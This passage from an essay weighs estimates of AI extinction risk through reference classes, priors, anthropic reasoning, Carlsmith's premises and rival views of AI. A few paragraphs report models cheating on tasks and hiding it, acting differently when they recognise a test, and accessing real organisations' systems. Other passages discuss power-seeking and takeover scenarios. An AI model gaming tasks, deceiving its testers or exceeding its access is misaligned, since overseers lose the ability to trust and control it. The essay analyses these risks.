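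The last two classes in the table, products and existing AI systems, add little. Manufacturers or regulators recall about 59% of car models within fifty years, and 8% for a fault that could kill. The chance of dying from recalled meat is about 1 in 5 billion. The highest and lowest figures for products differ by a factor of nearly three billion, so the class gives almost no guidance until someone decides which kind of fault corresponds to extinction. For existing AI systems, Freitas-Groff fitted several statistical curves to the few recorded deaths and extrapolated them to eight billion deaths. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and he considers the class uninformative about extinction.

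He concludes that the classes together support a probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The underlying figures cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, so the risk by 2070 would be lower if such AI arrives late or never. His weighted arithmetic mean is about 4%, while his weighted geometric mean, which gives very low estimates more influence, is about 0.03%. As with the two camps of experts, the method of averaging changes the answer by a factor of more than 100.

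### Control without extinction

Freitas-Groff gets a range of 5% to 60% for control over resources, with averages of 16% to 26%. He was surprised that these were so much higher than the figures for extinction, and he takes them as support for worrying about AI that runs the world without killing anyone.

This result is weaker than it looks. In the class he trusts most, newly dominant species, the averages for extinction and control over fifty years are nearly equal, at 6.7% and 6%. The gap comes from the other classes, where "control" means very different things. American governments spend about 44% of national income, but voters can replace them, and most people wouldn't call that a takeover. For inventions, he uses the probability that a major invention transforms the world, which he acknowledges isn't a share of anything. The 31% average for existing AI systems must be wrong, because the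 lowest estimate listed for that class is 34%.

He also points out that AI control over resources could turn out to be good for people, so the 16% to 26% is not an estimate of existential catastrophe and is not comparable to a p(doom). Past cases support only the modest conclusion that AI is more likely to end human control than human life, because groups have gained power over others far more often than they have exterminated them.

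### Seven harmless inventions, or eighty-one

Many people consider inventions the natural reference class for AI, and no invention has caused human extinction. A short record without a disaster doesn't show that disaster is impossible, though some people conclude from this one that the base rate is zero and that any estimate should start there.

The standard remedy is to begin with a prior, meaning a spread of belief over possible rates, and update it with the record. Suppose every threatening invention has the same unknown chance *p* of causing extinction. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior for *p* works as if you had already seen *a* extinctions and *b* harmless inventions. After *n* more inventions, all harmless, the estimate for the next one is

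*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which statisticians often choose when they want to assume little. Using this prior is equivalent to having already seen half an extinction and half a harmless invention, so the estimate becomes 0.5/(*n* + 1).

To find *n*, he searched a timeline of historic inventions for those that could have seemed, at the time, to threaten something like extinction. When he counted each invention separately, he got 81, and the formula gives 0.5/82, or 0.6%. When he grouped similar inventions, he got nine categories and an estimate of 5%. He also estimated what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk and applied that share to the past, which gave about seven threatening inventions and an estimate of 0.5/8, or 6.25%.

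The estimate also depends on the prior. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely and looks just as neutral as the Jeffreys prior, but it gives 1/(*n* + 2), nearly twice the Jeffreys estimate. Both priors give the first threatening invention a 50% chance of killing everyone, which hardly anybody believes. Someone who starts at about 1% could use Beta(0.01, 1) instead.

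| Prior | Before any inventions | After 7 harmless ones | After 81 harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.25% | 0.6% |
| Sceptical, Beta(0.01, 1) | 1% | 0.12% | 0.012% |

The highest and lowest results after counting inventions differ by a factor of about 900, even though everyone in the table agrees that no invention has killed everyone. They differ only in how they count inventions and in what they believed beforehand. The numerator in the formula comes entirely from the prior, because there have been no extinctions to count. Freitas-Groff himself thinks the Jeffreys estimates are too high and suggests treating them as something like an upper limit.

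The record still provides some evidence about the risk. If each threatening invention had a 5% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving seven of them would be 0.95⁷, or 70%, so surviving seven is hardly evidence against a 5% rate. The chance of surviving 81 would be only 1.6%. Freitas-Groff calculates the rate that would leave just a 1% chance of surviving them all, which is 48% for seven inventions and 5.5% for 81. This calculation doesn't require a prior, but it depends even more on the number of inventions counted.

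To know which count is right, we have to decide how threatening an invention must be to be included, which is the reference class problem again. A long list has to include inventions that were only slightly threatening, and their harmlessness is weak evidence about something much more dangerous. A list limited to the most alarming inventions is too short to rule much out. The formula also treats AI as another invention of the same kind. Past inventions did nothing until someone used them, while the main worry about advanced AI is that it will act on its own. If that difference matters, even a perfect count of harmless inventions would be a poor guide to the risk from AI.

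### Predictions of doom that failed

Another popular reference class is predictions that the world would end. All of them have failed, but nobody would be here to count one that had come true. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues that we are therefore bound to underestimate the risk of the world ending. It draws on Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, who gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the histories that nobody could have survived to observe.

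If this argument is right, it also undermines the calculation about inventions, because nobody could have observed an invention that killed everyone. But Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow doesn't bias estimates based on the historical record. A commenter called Trammell gave a simple example in a forum discussion of the paper started by Rose (2024). Suppose your planet is either safe or has a 50% chance of being destroyed at the end of the first year, and you think the two are equally likely. You then find yourself alive in the second year. The probability that your planet is the dangerous kind should fall from 50% to

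(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

The same reasoning applies to rain as to destruction. If you are equally likely to live in a place where it never rains or in one where it rains on half of all days, then after one dry day the probability that you live in the rainy place also falls to one third, even though you would have been alive to see the rain. So survival is evidence of safety just as dry weather is evidence of a dry climate. If you estimate the probability of something that has never happened from its past frequency, you will wrongly get zero. This mistake is the same for rain as for destruction, and in both cases you can avoid it by starting from a prior, as in the calculation about inventions.

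*Against Anthropic Shadow*, by Toby Crisford, makes a similar point about a planet where a catastrophe can change the colour of the sky. People who still see a blue sky after a million years will tend to have had fewer catastrophes than usual. This is no reason to correct their estimates of the danger upwards, because once they know their history, they can't learn anything more about the danger from the colour of the sky.

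Not everyone in Rose's discussion was fully convinced. Lukas Finnveden worked through a case with two planets and found that, starting from 50%, two leading rules for reasoning about one's own existence lead to slightly different answers, 36% and 39%. He didn't think any effect of this kind was large. Scott Alexander, who writes a popular blog about science and reasoning, thought an anthropic shadow might still exist for people willing to accept some strange assumptions about which observers to count themselves among. Even so, the claim that survival teaches us nothing looks wrong, and people who dismiss failed doomsday predictions for that reason do so too quickly.

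A better reason to give failed doomsday predictions little weight is that they mostly concern something else. If someone had counted 1,000 of them, the Jeffreys formula would give the next one a probability of 0.5/1,001, or 0.05%. But if astronomers then measured a giant asteroid on course to hit the Earth, nobody would lower its chance of arriving to 0.05% because of those 1,000 failures. The measurements would put this prediction in a different and much smaller class. Warnings about AI fall somewhere in between. They rest on arguments and experiments that other people can examine, which most prophecies don't, but they have nothing like the physics that supports the astronomers' prediction. How much the past failures should count against them depends on how good the arguments are.

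People also cite past fears unrelated to the end of the world. In a 2024 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discusses the argument that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. He answers that people worried too little about tobacco and about lead in petrol. Choosing between these examples would require showing whether false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, which he suspects nobody has done and may be impossible. An example is also almost no evidence if the speaker went looking for it, since everyone already knew that at least one such case must exist.

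Alexander finds the same fault in arguments from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is an analogy, not a base rate, so it can't show that superhuman AI is likely, let alone that it would kill anyone.

Unlike extinction, lesser disasters leave witnesses, so a careful count of past warnings of mass death would include warnings that came true as well as ones that didn't. We could use that count to estimate how often serious warnings of this kind come true, but we would still need to estimate how likely mass death is to lead to extinction.

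### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use humanity's survival record, the longest record available, to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including any nobody has thought of. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. If the record starts with the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second bound becomes 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century.

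They also checked whether survivorship bias could distort their limits. Science might take so long to develop that only species with long histories can ever do this calculation. In their simplest model, this could change the limits by at most a factor of two. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the rare species that did develop science would mostly have done so unusually early, so they would have short histories, whereas ours is long. The argument fails only if science almost never develops early, which they think is implausible because some human groups were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before the practice became widespread.

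Other evidence fits these limits. A typical mammal species has less than a two-in-a-million chance of going extinct in a given year, *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.7 million years, and asteroids big enough to threaten us hit Earth millions of years apart. These limits are about as well supported as any estimate of human extinction risk can be.

Humanity's record of survival hardly applies to AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that their limits on extinction risk hold only for risks that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Our ancestors survived volcanoes and disease, but they never faced a machine more capable than themselves, so their survival can't show that we would survive one.

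The same method gives a much weaker result for new risks. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, or for 81 years. By the one-in-ten standard, that record only shows that their yearly risk of causing extinction is probably below 2.8%, and a steady yearly risk of 2.8% would make extinction within a century very likely. Superhuman AI has no record, so the method can't set any upper limit on its risk.

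If anything, human inventions look more dangerous when compared with the natural limit. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for nature. They conclude that humanity probably faces more danger from its own technology than from nature, but admit that this part of the argument is much more speculative.

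### Is any of these classes good enough?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor rank events by how well past cases predict them, starting with coin tosses. Car accidents come next, because an insurer's estimate might change by 20% if it used different data. Past cases are a weaker guide to political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but Philip Tetlock argued that forecasters could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is much less like anything in the past, so they deny that we can use past cases to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or whether people will lose control of it.

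They are right about the first question. None of Freitas-Groff's classes gives the chance that superhuman AI will exist, because he assumes that it does. They go a little too far on the second question. Cases in which a more capable species met a less capable one, as when humans met mammoths, bear loosely on what happens once a more capable AI exists. But AI developers choose how to train their systems, while the less capable species in those cases had no part in designing the more capable one, and nobody can tell from the fossil record how much difference that will make.

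Freitas-Groff had already answered the complaint about "reference class tennis" by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results shows what range is reasonable, and that comparing the classes shows which one a person must rely on to get a high or low estimate.

The last of these points is the strongest. Apart from car recalls, the only reference class in his study that gives an extinction probability of around 50% or more is large animals after humans arrived. A person whose estimate from history is that high must think AI will resemble humans more than any other species or invention, while someone whose estimate is far below 1% must think it resembles either an asteroid or a long list of mostly mild inventions. People who disagree can then discuss whether AI would act on its own aims, the feature that separates these classes, instead of comparing percentages.

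The claim about a reasonable range is much weaker. The top of his range is about 1,700 times the bottom. The range includes estimates of 10%, 5% (from AI Impacts' respondents) and 0.38% (from the median superforecaster), so it can't settle the disagreements between them. Its limits also depend on which reference classes one person thought of and how he weighted them. He calls the work rough and expects that he missed some.

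People who defend historical rates often ask what the alternative is. Hanson, as quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, complains that his critics call such rates arbitrary but appeal only to uncertainty and offer no other basis for an estimate. This is a fair objection to anyone who rejects his rates but gives a confident estimate of their own. However, the lack of an alternative doesn't make the rates more reliable. Sceptics who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that no reference class is informative also can't cite harmless inventions or failed predictions of doom as evidence that the risk is low.

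The classes are still useful for working out how much more evidence a confident opinion would need. Freitas-Groff recommends starting with a base rate and multiplying its odds by the strength of any further argument. Someone who starts at 1 in 6, the top of his range, has odds of 1 to 5. To reach 99%, they need arguments that are about 500 times as likely to look this convincing in a world where extinction is coming as in one where it isn't. From 1 in 10,000, the bottom of the range, they would need a factor of about a million. To get down to one in a million, they would have to divide the odds by 100 from the bottom of the range and by 200,000 from the top. None of the six classes can supply factors of that size, so nearly all of the confidence at either extreme has to come from arguments about AI itself.

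## How far can arguments about AI itself take us?

Ines's four premises resemble a shortened form of an argument that forecasters and philosophers have been scrutinizing since 2021. The full version appears in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of six premises and multiplies them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070.

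### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to foresee what gaining power over people would do for them. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

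1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%). The other 20% covers a world in which collections of specialised tools do the same work without any system that plans.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
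4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The worry that AI systems might seek power comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, with an AI system that resists anyone who tries to stop it.

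Premise 3 is that safe AI is harder to build than flawed AI that developers would still want to deploy, not that safe AI is impossible. If a safe system takes years longer to build than a flawed one that passes its tests and earns money, some developers will probably deploy the flawed one. Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of only 40% because he expected ordinary testing to catch many faults, and he wasn't sure how often a system would successfully pretend to be safer than it was.

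None of the six premises requires anyone to die. If we replace the last one with Ines's 50% chance that everyone dies after AI takes control, the product falls to 2.7%, an estimate of extinction by this route. The date also matters. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, responded to Coxon's warning in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He rejects extinction by 2030 but accepts that AI poses many real risks. A reader could agree with him and still accept all six premises for 2070.

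In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without changing his original probabilities for the six premises. He had never claimed that those probabilities were very reliable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and the result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high probabilities for every premise.

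Moderate figures can produce a range like that. The table shifts the probability of each premise by 15 percentage points, except that the sixth can only rise to 99%. The last column gives superforecasters' answers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | 15 points lower | 15 points higher | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 65% | 95% | 90% |
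| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 25% | 55% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 25% | 55% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 99% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.8% | 18% | 0.2% |

The high result is about 22 times the low one. A person who is generally hopeful about AI will tend to err in the same direction on every premise, so the errors are unlikely to cancel out.

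### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, asked its superforecasters about the six premises and collected their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports that they put the overall probability at 1%, a fifth of his original estimate.

Surprisingly, the superforecasters found the first three premises more probable than he did, giving them a combined probability of 42% compared with his 21%. They thought it quite likely that people will be able to build such systems, will want to, and will find safe versions much harder to build. But their last three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Their lower overall estimate therefore comes entirely from their views about what happens after a dangerous system is deployed, especially premise 5, to which they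 gave 5% and he gave 40%.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. He didn't find the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive, and he wasn't sure how well their record on short-range questions applied to this one. He also thought the sixth premise was largely a question of ethics, because it concerns how bad a future run by AI would be. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimate somewhat, because higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so lower ones had to make him less confident.

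The superforecasters' own answers also contain a gap. Their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, although they gave 1% for all six being true. This doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake, because the product of a group's medians doesn't have to equal the group's median overall estimate. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 50%, another gives them 50% and 20%, and a third gives 20% to both. The median for each premise is 20%, and the two medians multiply to 4%. But the forecasters' overall estimates are 10%, 10% and 4%, with a median of 10%.

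Others who worked through Carlsmith's premises reached much higher estimates. Open Philanthropy had earlier asked a group of reviewers, many of them AI safety researchers, for their figures. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which built an interactive model from Carlsmith's premises, the reviewers' median implied a 9.15% chance of catastrophe. A few reviewers didn't accept how he divided up the question. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a three-premise version that Carlsmith had put in an appendix. Carlsmith gave those premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, or about 5% in all. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in all.

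People have therefore used the same argument to reach figures from 0.2% to 77%. Its validity alone can't justify confidence in any of them. It is useful for identifying the step on which people disagree.

### Two opposite mistakes

People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes the story less likely to be true. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion and a break in relations together can't be more likely than a break in relations alone.

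Scenarios of AI catastrophe invite the same mistake. In one from Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a foreign state's spy drones approach a robotics company. The company destroys the drones and counterattacks without permission. Its own government turns on it, armed conflicts break out between companies and governments around the world, and one company releases a lethal pathogen while keeping the vaccine for its staff. The story is a reply to people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. This exact sequence is extremely unlikely, and finding it gripping is not evidence that it will happen.

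Splitting an event into steps and multiplying their probabilities guards against this, but it can also make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, illustrates this with an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which implied about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied about 75%.

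Yudkowsky identifies three faults in this kind of reasoning. People forget that each step's probability should assume all the earlier steps have happened, or they remember but adjust their estimates far too little when only imagining those steps. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid figures like 95% for fear of sounding overconfident, so a longer list of steps nearly always gives a smaller product. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that one of Silver's stages, a fight at the party convention, was unnecessary because Trump already had enough delegates.

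The first fault can make a large difference to an estimate of AI risk. Suppose advanced AI is either hard to control or easy to control, and you think the two are equally likely. If it is hard, each of three dangerous steps has an 80% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

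The naive product is too low because the first step going wrong is a sign that AI is hard to control, which makes the later steps more likely. The correct probabilities to multiply are 50%, 68% and 76%.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is still valid if the steps are necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds of cryonics (being frozen after death and later revived) an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in a note added to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that his figures had been conditional all along. One reader recalled that top forecasters in Tetlock's tournament multiplied probabilities in this way all the time. Calling an estimate a multiple-stage fallacy doesn't refute it unless the critic says which figure is wrong.

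Carlsmith discussed these dangers himself. He wrote the three-premise version partly to test whether the number of steps was lowering his estimate, and he again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because he already knew which answer would match his first. He also treated the product of the six premises' probabilities as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

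His estimate excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power. Critch and Tsimerman sort every way that AI could kill all or nearly all humans into five groups, according to who intends the deaths: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. In their example where nobody intends them, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. If each of the five groups had an independent 2% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

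This method can also be abused. Just as a sceptic can keep adding steps, an alarmed person can keep adding routes and give each one a modest-sounding 2%. They can also keep adding conditions for survival. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* criticises Carlsmith for framing the problem as avoiding a catastrophe instead of asking how humanity reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If getting there takes five achievements, each with an 80% chance, we have only a 33% chance of managing all five, but that estimate is fair only if every one of them is really necessary.

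### Near certainty and normal technology

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that we should expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause extinction. They don't reach this conclusion by multiplying middling probabilities. They and their colleagues at MIRI make a shorter case in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which rests on four claims about such AI.

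The direct argument for extinction risk rests on four claims. The first is that AI progress won't stop at the human level. In Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten a human professional to never losing to one. The second is that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals. Soares argues that designing something that works in the real world means concentrating on the few details that decide the outcome, which he counts as planning. The third is that its goals will very probably be the wrong ones, because developers don't understand the internal workings of the AI systems they train. The last is that wrong goals would be lethal. Soares thinks intelligence is the main thing an AI would need, because it could earn money anonymously online, pay people to do laboratory work, and have them build tiny machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once.

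The conclusion applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. A person could accept it and still have a low p(doom) if they expected governments to prevent this from happening. Soares also told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already argued that extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy, published the best-known rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, in 2025. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades. They argue that useful inventions spread slowly because organisations have to adapt, and that people demand more proof of reliability as the stakes rise. In their view, a system that pursued its instructions with no common sense would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important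 one. They accept that a system might deceive its testers but see this as an engineering problem. They also put much of their trust in defences that work even when the AI behaves badly, such as restricted access, monitoring and better protection against cyberattacks.

Narayanan had taken a similar position earlier with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they argued that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from the people who control it. That history is a reason to worry about misuse, but the argument assumes that people will stay in control of AI.

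| Question | Yudkowsky and Soares | Narayanan and Kapoor | Can anyone test it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI far surpass people? | Yes, probably soon after reaching the human level | At some tasks, but people with good tools will keep up at many that bring power | Yes, task by task |
| Will it pursue goals of its own? | Very probably | Perhaps, but faults will show up in minor jobs first | Partly, in existing systems |
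| Can developers give it the right goals? | Very probably not with present methods | They needn't do so perfectly if other safeguards limit the damage | Partly, but only in systems weaker than the ones at issue |
| Would failure kill everyone? | Yes | Very unlikely, because people decide how much power to give it | Hardly at all |

The two sides disagree most about whether AI will need our permission to gain power. If it must earn each new responsibility through good behaviour, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have many chances to notice a problem and limit it. But if it can hack, persuade and invent its way to power from a single internet connection, slow adoption by businesses offers little protection. Carlsmith doubted Soares's story on this point, saying that such scenarios become harder to tell without nanotechnology, engineered diseases and unlimited hacking ability. Soares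 replied that any one of several such abilities would be enough. The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith on much the same point.

Recent events count against Narayanan and Kapoor on the first question, at least in mathematics. They predicted that AI would quickly overtake people at few real-world intellectual tasks. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, Critch's co-author, won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Immediately afterwards he announced that he was giving up mathematical research, partly because he saw little future in the kind he enjoyed. But excelling at mathematics doesn't show that a system can take over an economy or an army, and their view on that question matters most for extinction risk.

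### What today's models can show

In 2021, Carlsmith left a 20% chance that nobody would have much reason to build AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks. That would be hard to defend now that companies compete to sell them. But even complete certainty about his first two premises would raise the product of his probabilities only from 5% to 10%. The rest of the difference between him and Soares comes from the premises about control.

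*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's third premise into the claim that capable systems will develop goals that conflict with ours and the claim that systems with such goals will seek power to achieve them. This is helpful because evidence for the first claim isn't automatically evidence for the second.

Plenty of evidence shows that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose, and say that early examples exist. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers found models that cheated on tasks and hid it, or behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test. Anthropic has said that its models accessed the systems of three real organisations during testing, according to a headline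 in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

These findings make it hard to believe that AI systems will simply do what their developers intend. They are much weaker evidence that a system will form a lasting aim and pursue it across many situations. A model might break into a computer because it misunderstood the limits of its task, because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means, or because the access would serve some later purpose. Only the last explanation closely resembles what Carlsmith and Soares fear, and the break-in alone would look much the same in each case.

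Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may be safe or may have recognised that it was being tested. Researchers can try to distinguish the two by making tests more realistic or by studying what happens inside the network. Until they can do so reliably, no test can count against the theory of someone who takes every failure as confirmation and explains away every success as deception.

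Mathematical proofs haven't settled the matter either. Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to these results, one of which Soares co-wrote. A general difficulty is that a theorem about most possible goals doesn't establish which goals training will produce, because developers choose the training and don't pick goals at random.

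Premises 4 and 5 are even further from anything experiments have tested. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards extinction needs its own evidence. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why people would fail to intervene, and then why no scattered group would survive and adapt. A model that can break into three organisations provides some evidence about the start of that sequence but almost none about its end. The same lack of evidence also weakens the case for being sure that people would intervene in time.

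### Allowing for a flawed argument

A careful argument that gives 5% really establishes something weaker, which is that the risk is 5% if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

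They give the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

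The chance that an argument about AI contains a serious flaw is much higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received close scrutiny, and most of those papers at least reported data that others could check. To be fairly generous, suppose an argument about AI has a one in five chance of being flawed, and the risk of extinction would be 2% if it were.

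| The argument's own estimate | Calculation | After allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.8 × 0.0001% + 0.2 × 2% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 2% | 4.4% |
| 99% | 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 2% | 80% |

The correction hardly changes Carlsmith's 5%, but it multiplies the sceptic's one in a million by 4,000 and lowers the 99% to 80%, which multiplies the chance of survival by twenty. To stay at either extreme, a person has to be extremely sure that their reasoning contains no important mistake, and few people have earned that confidence in a field with so little feedback.

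Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in an argument's calculations, its model and its underlying theory. Carlsmith's multiplication is easy to check. His model could be wrong if the six premises divide up the future badly, and he admitted to a general feeling that visions of this type usually turn out wrong in ways their authors didn't discuss. The theory could also be wrong, since Carlsmith, in his exchange with Soares, gave some probability to the idea that it is misguided to think of AI systems as roughly rational agents. Much of his argument and Soares's would then fail, because both rely on thinking of AI systems this way.

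Several independent arguments would be safer to rely on than one. If two of them each have a 20% chance of being flawed and share no assumptions, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. Rewording the same argument doesn't lower the chance that it is flawed.

The 2% in the calculation has to come from something other than the argument whose failure it is meant to cover, such as a survey, a reference class or a different argument about AI. So even Ines, who reasons entirely from the features of AI, ends up needing something like Ruth's experts or Omar's past cases. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* makes this explicit by having users weight the two kinds of view. If someone gives Carlsmith's 5% three times the weight of an outside view of 1%, the result is 4%, but the model can't be used to check whether three is the right weight.

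### A mathematician among the objections

Gowers, who assesses these arguments from outside the field, describes them as layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to people straight away, the next holds the standard replies, and above those are replies to the replies. He admits that until recently his own reasons for not worrying came from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released, and he suspects this was mainly because he had so little to offer beyond first objections.

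His main argument then was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. The usual reply is that instrumental convergence doesn't depend on feelings, since a chess program can sacrifice a knight to win without wanting anything in the human sense. A critic can answer that being able to plan in one area doesn't make a system seek power everywhere.

Soares claimed that any system able to design working machines must be steering towards outcomes in the world. Carlsmith pointed to squirrels, which store nuts for the winter but don't do everything else that would help them survive it. An AI might similarly produce excellent designs without any wider strategy. Soares agreed that building such a system would be a top priority if it were possible, but he didn't expect it to be. They disagree about how planning ability generalises in trained networks, which is a scientific question and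 a much better one than whether machines have desires.

Gowers also admits that he avoided the arguments for a long time because he feared they might persuade him and leave him with unwelcome moral duties. He had once put off reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because he had heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. People with this motive can keep a low estimate for years by never testing it, so a distinguished outsider who dismisses the risk may not have examined the arguments. When Gowers finally read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he finished it within a day and found it better than reviews had led him to expect.

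Exchanges between public figures haven't always got as far. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined to debate in person but offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) promised to respond to those reasons but also called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. In November Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay that separates AI safety from AI doom.

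Gowers remains uncertain, but he thinks anyone who dismisses the risk for a bottom-layer reason should at least know the standard reply and have an answer to it. He also doesn't need a precise p(doom) to support more research. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

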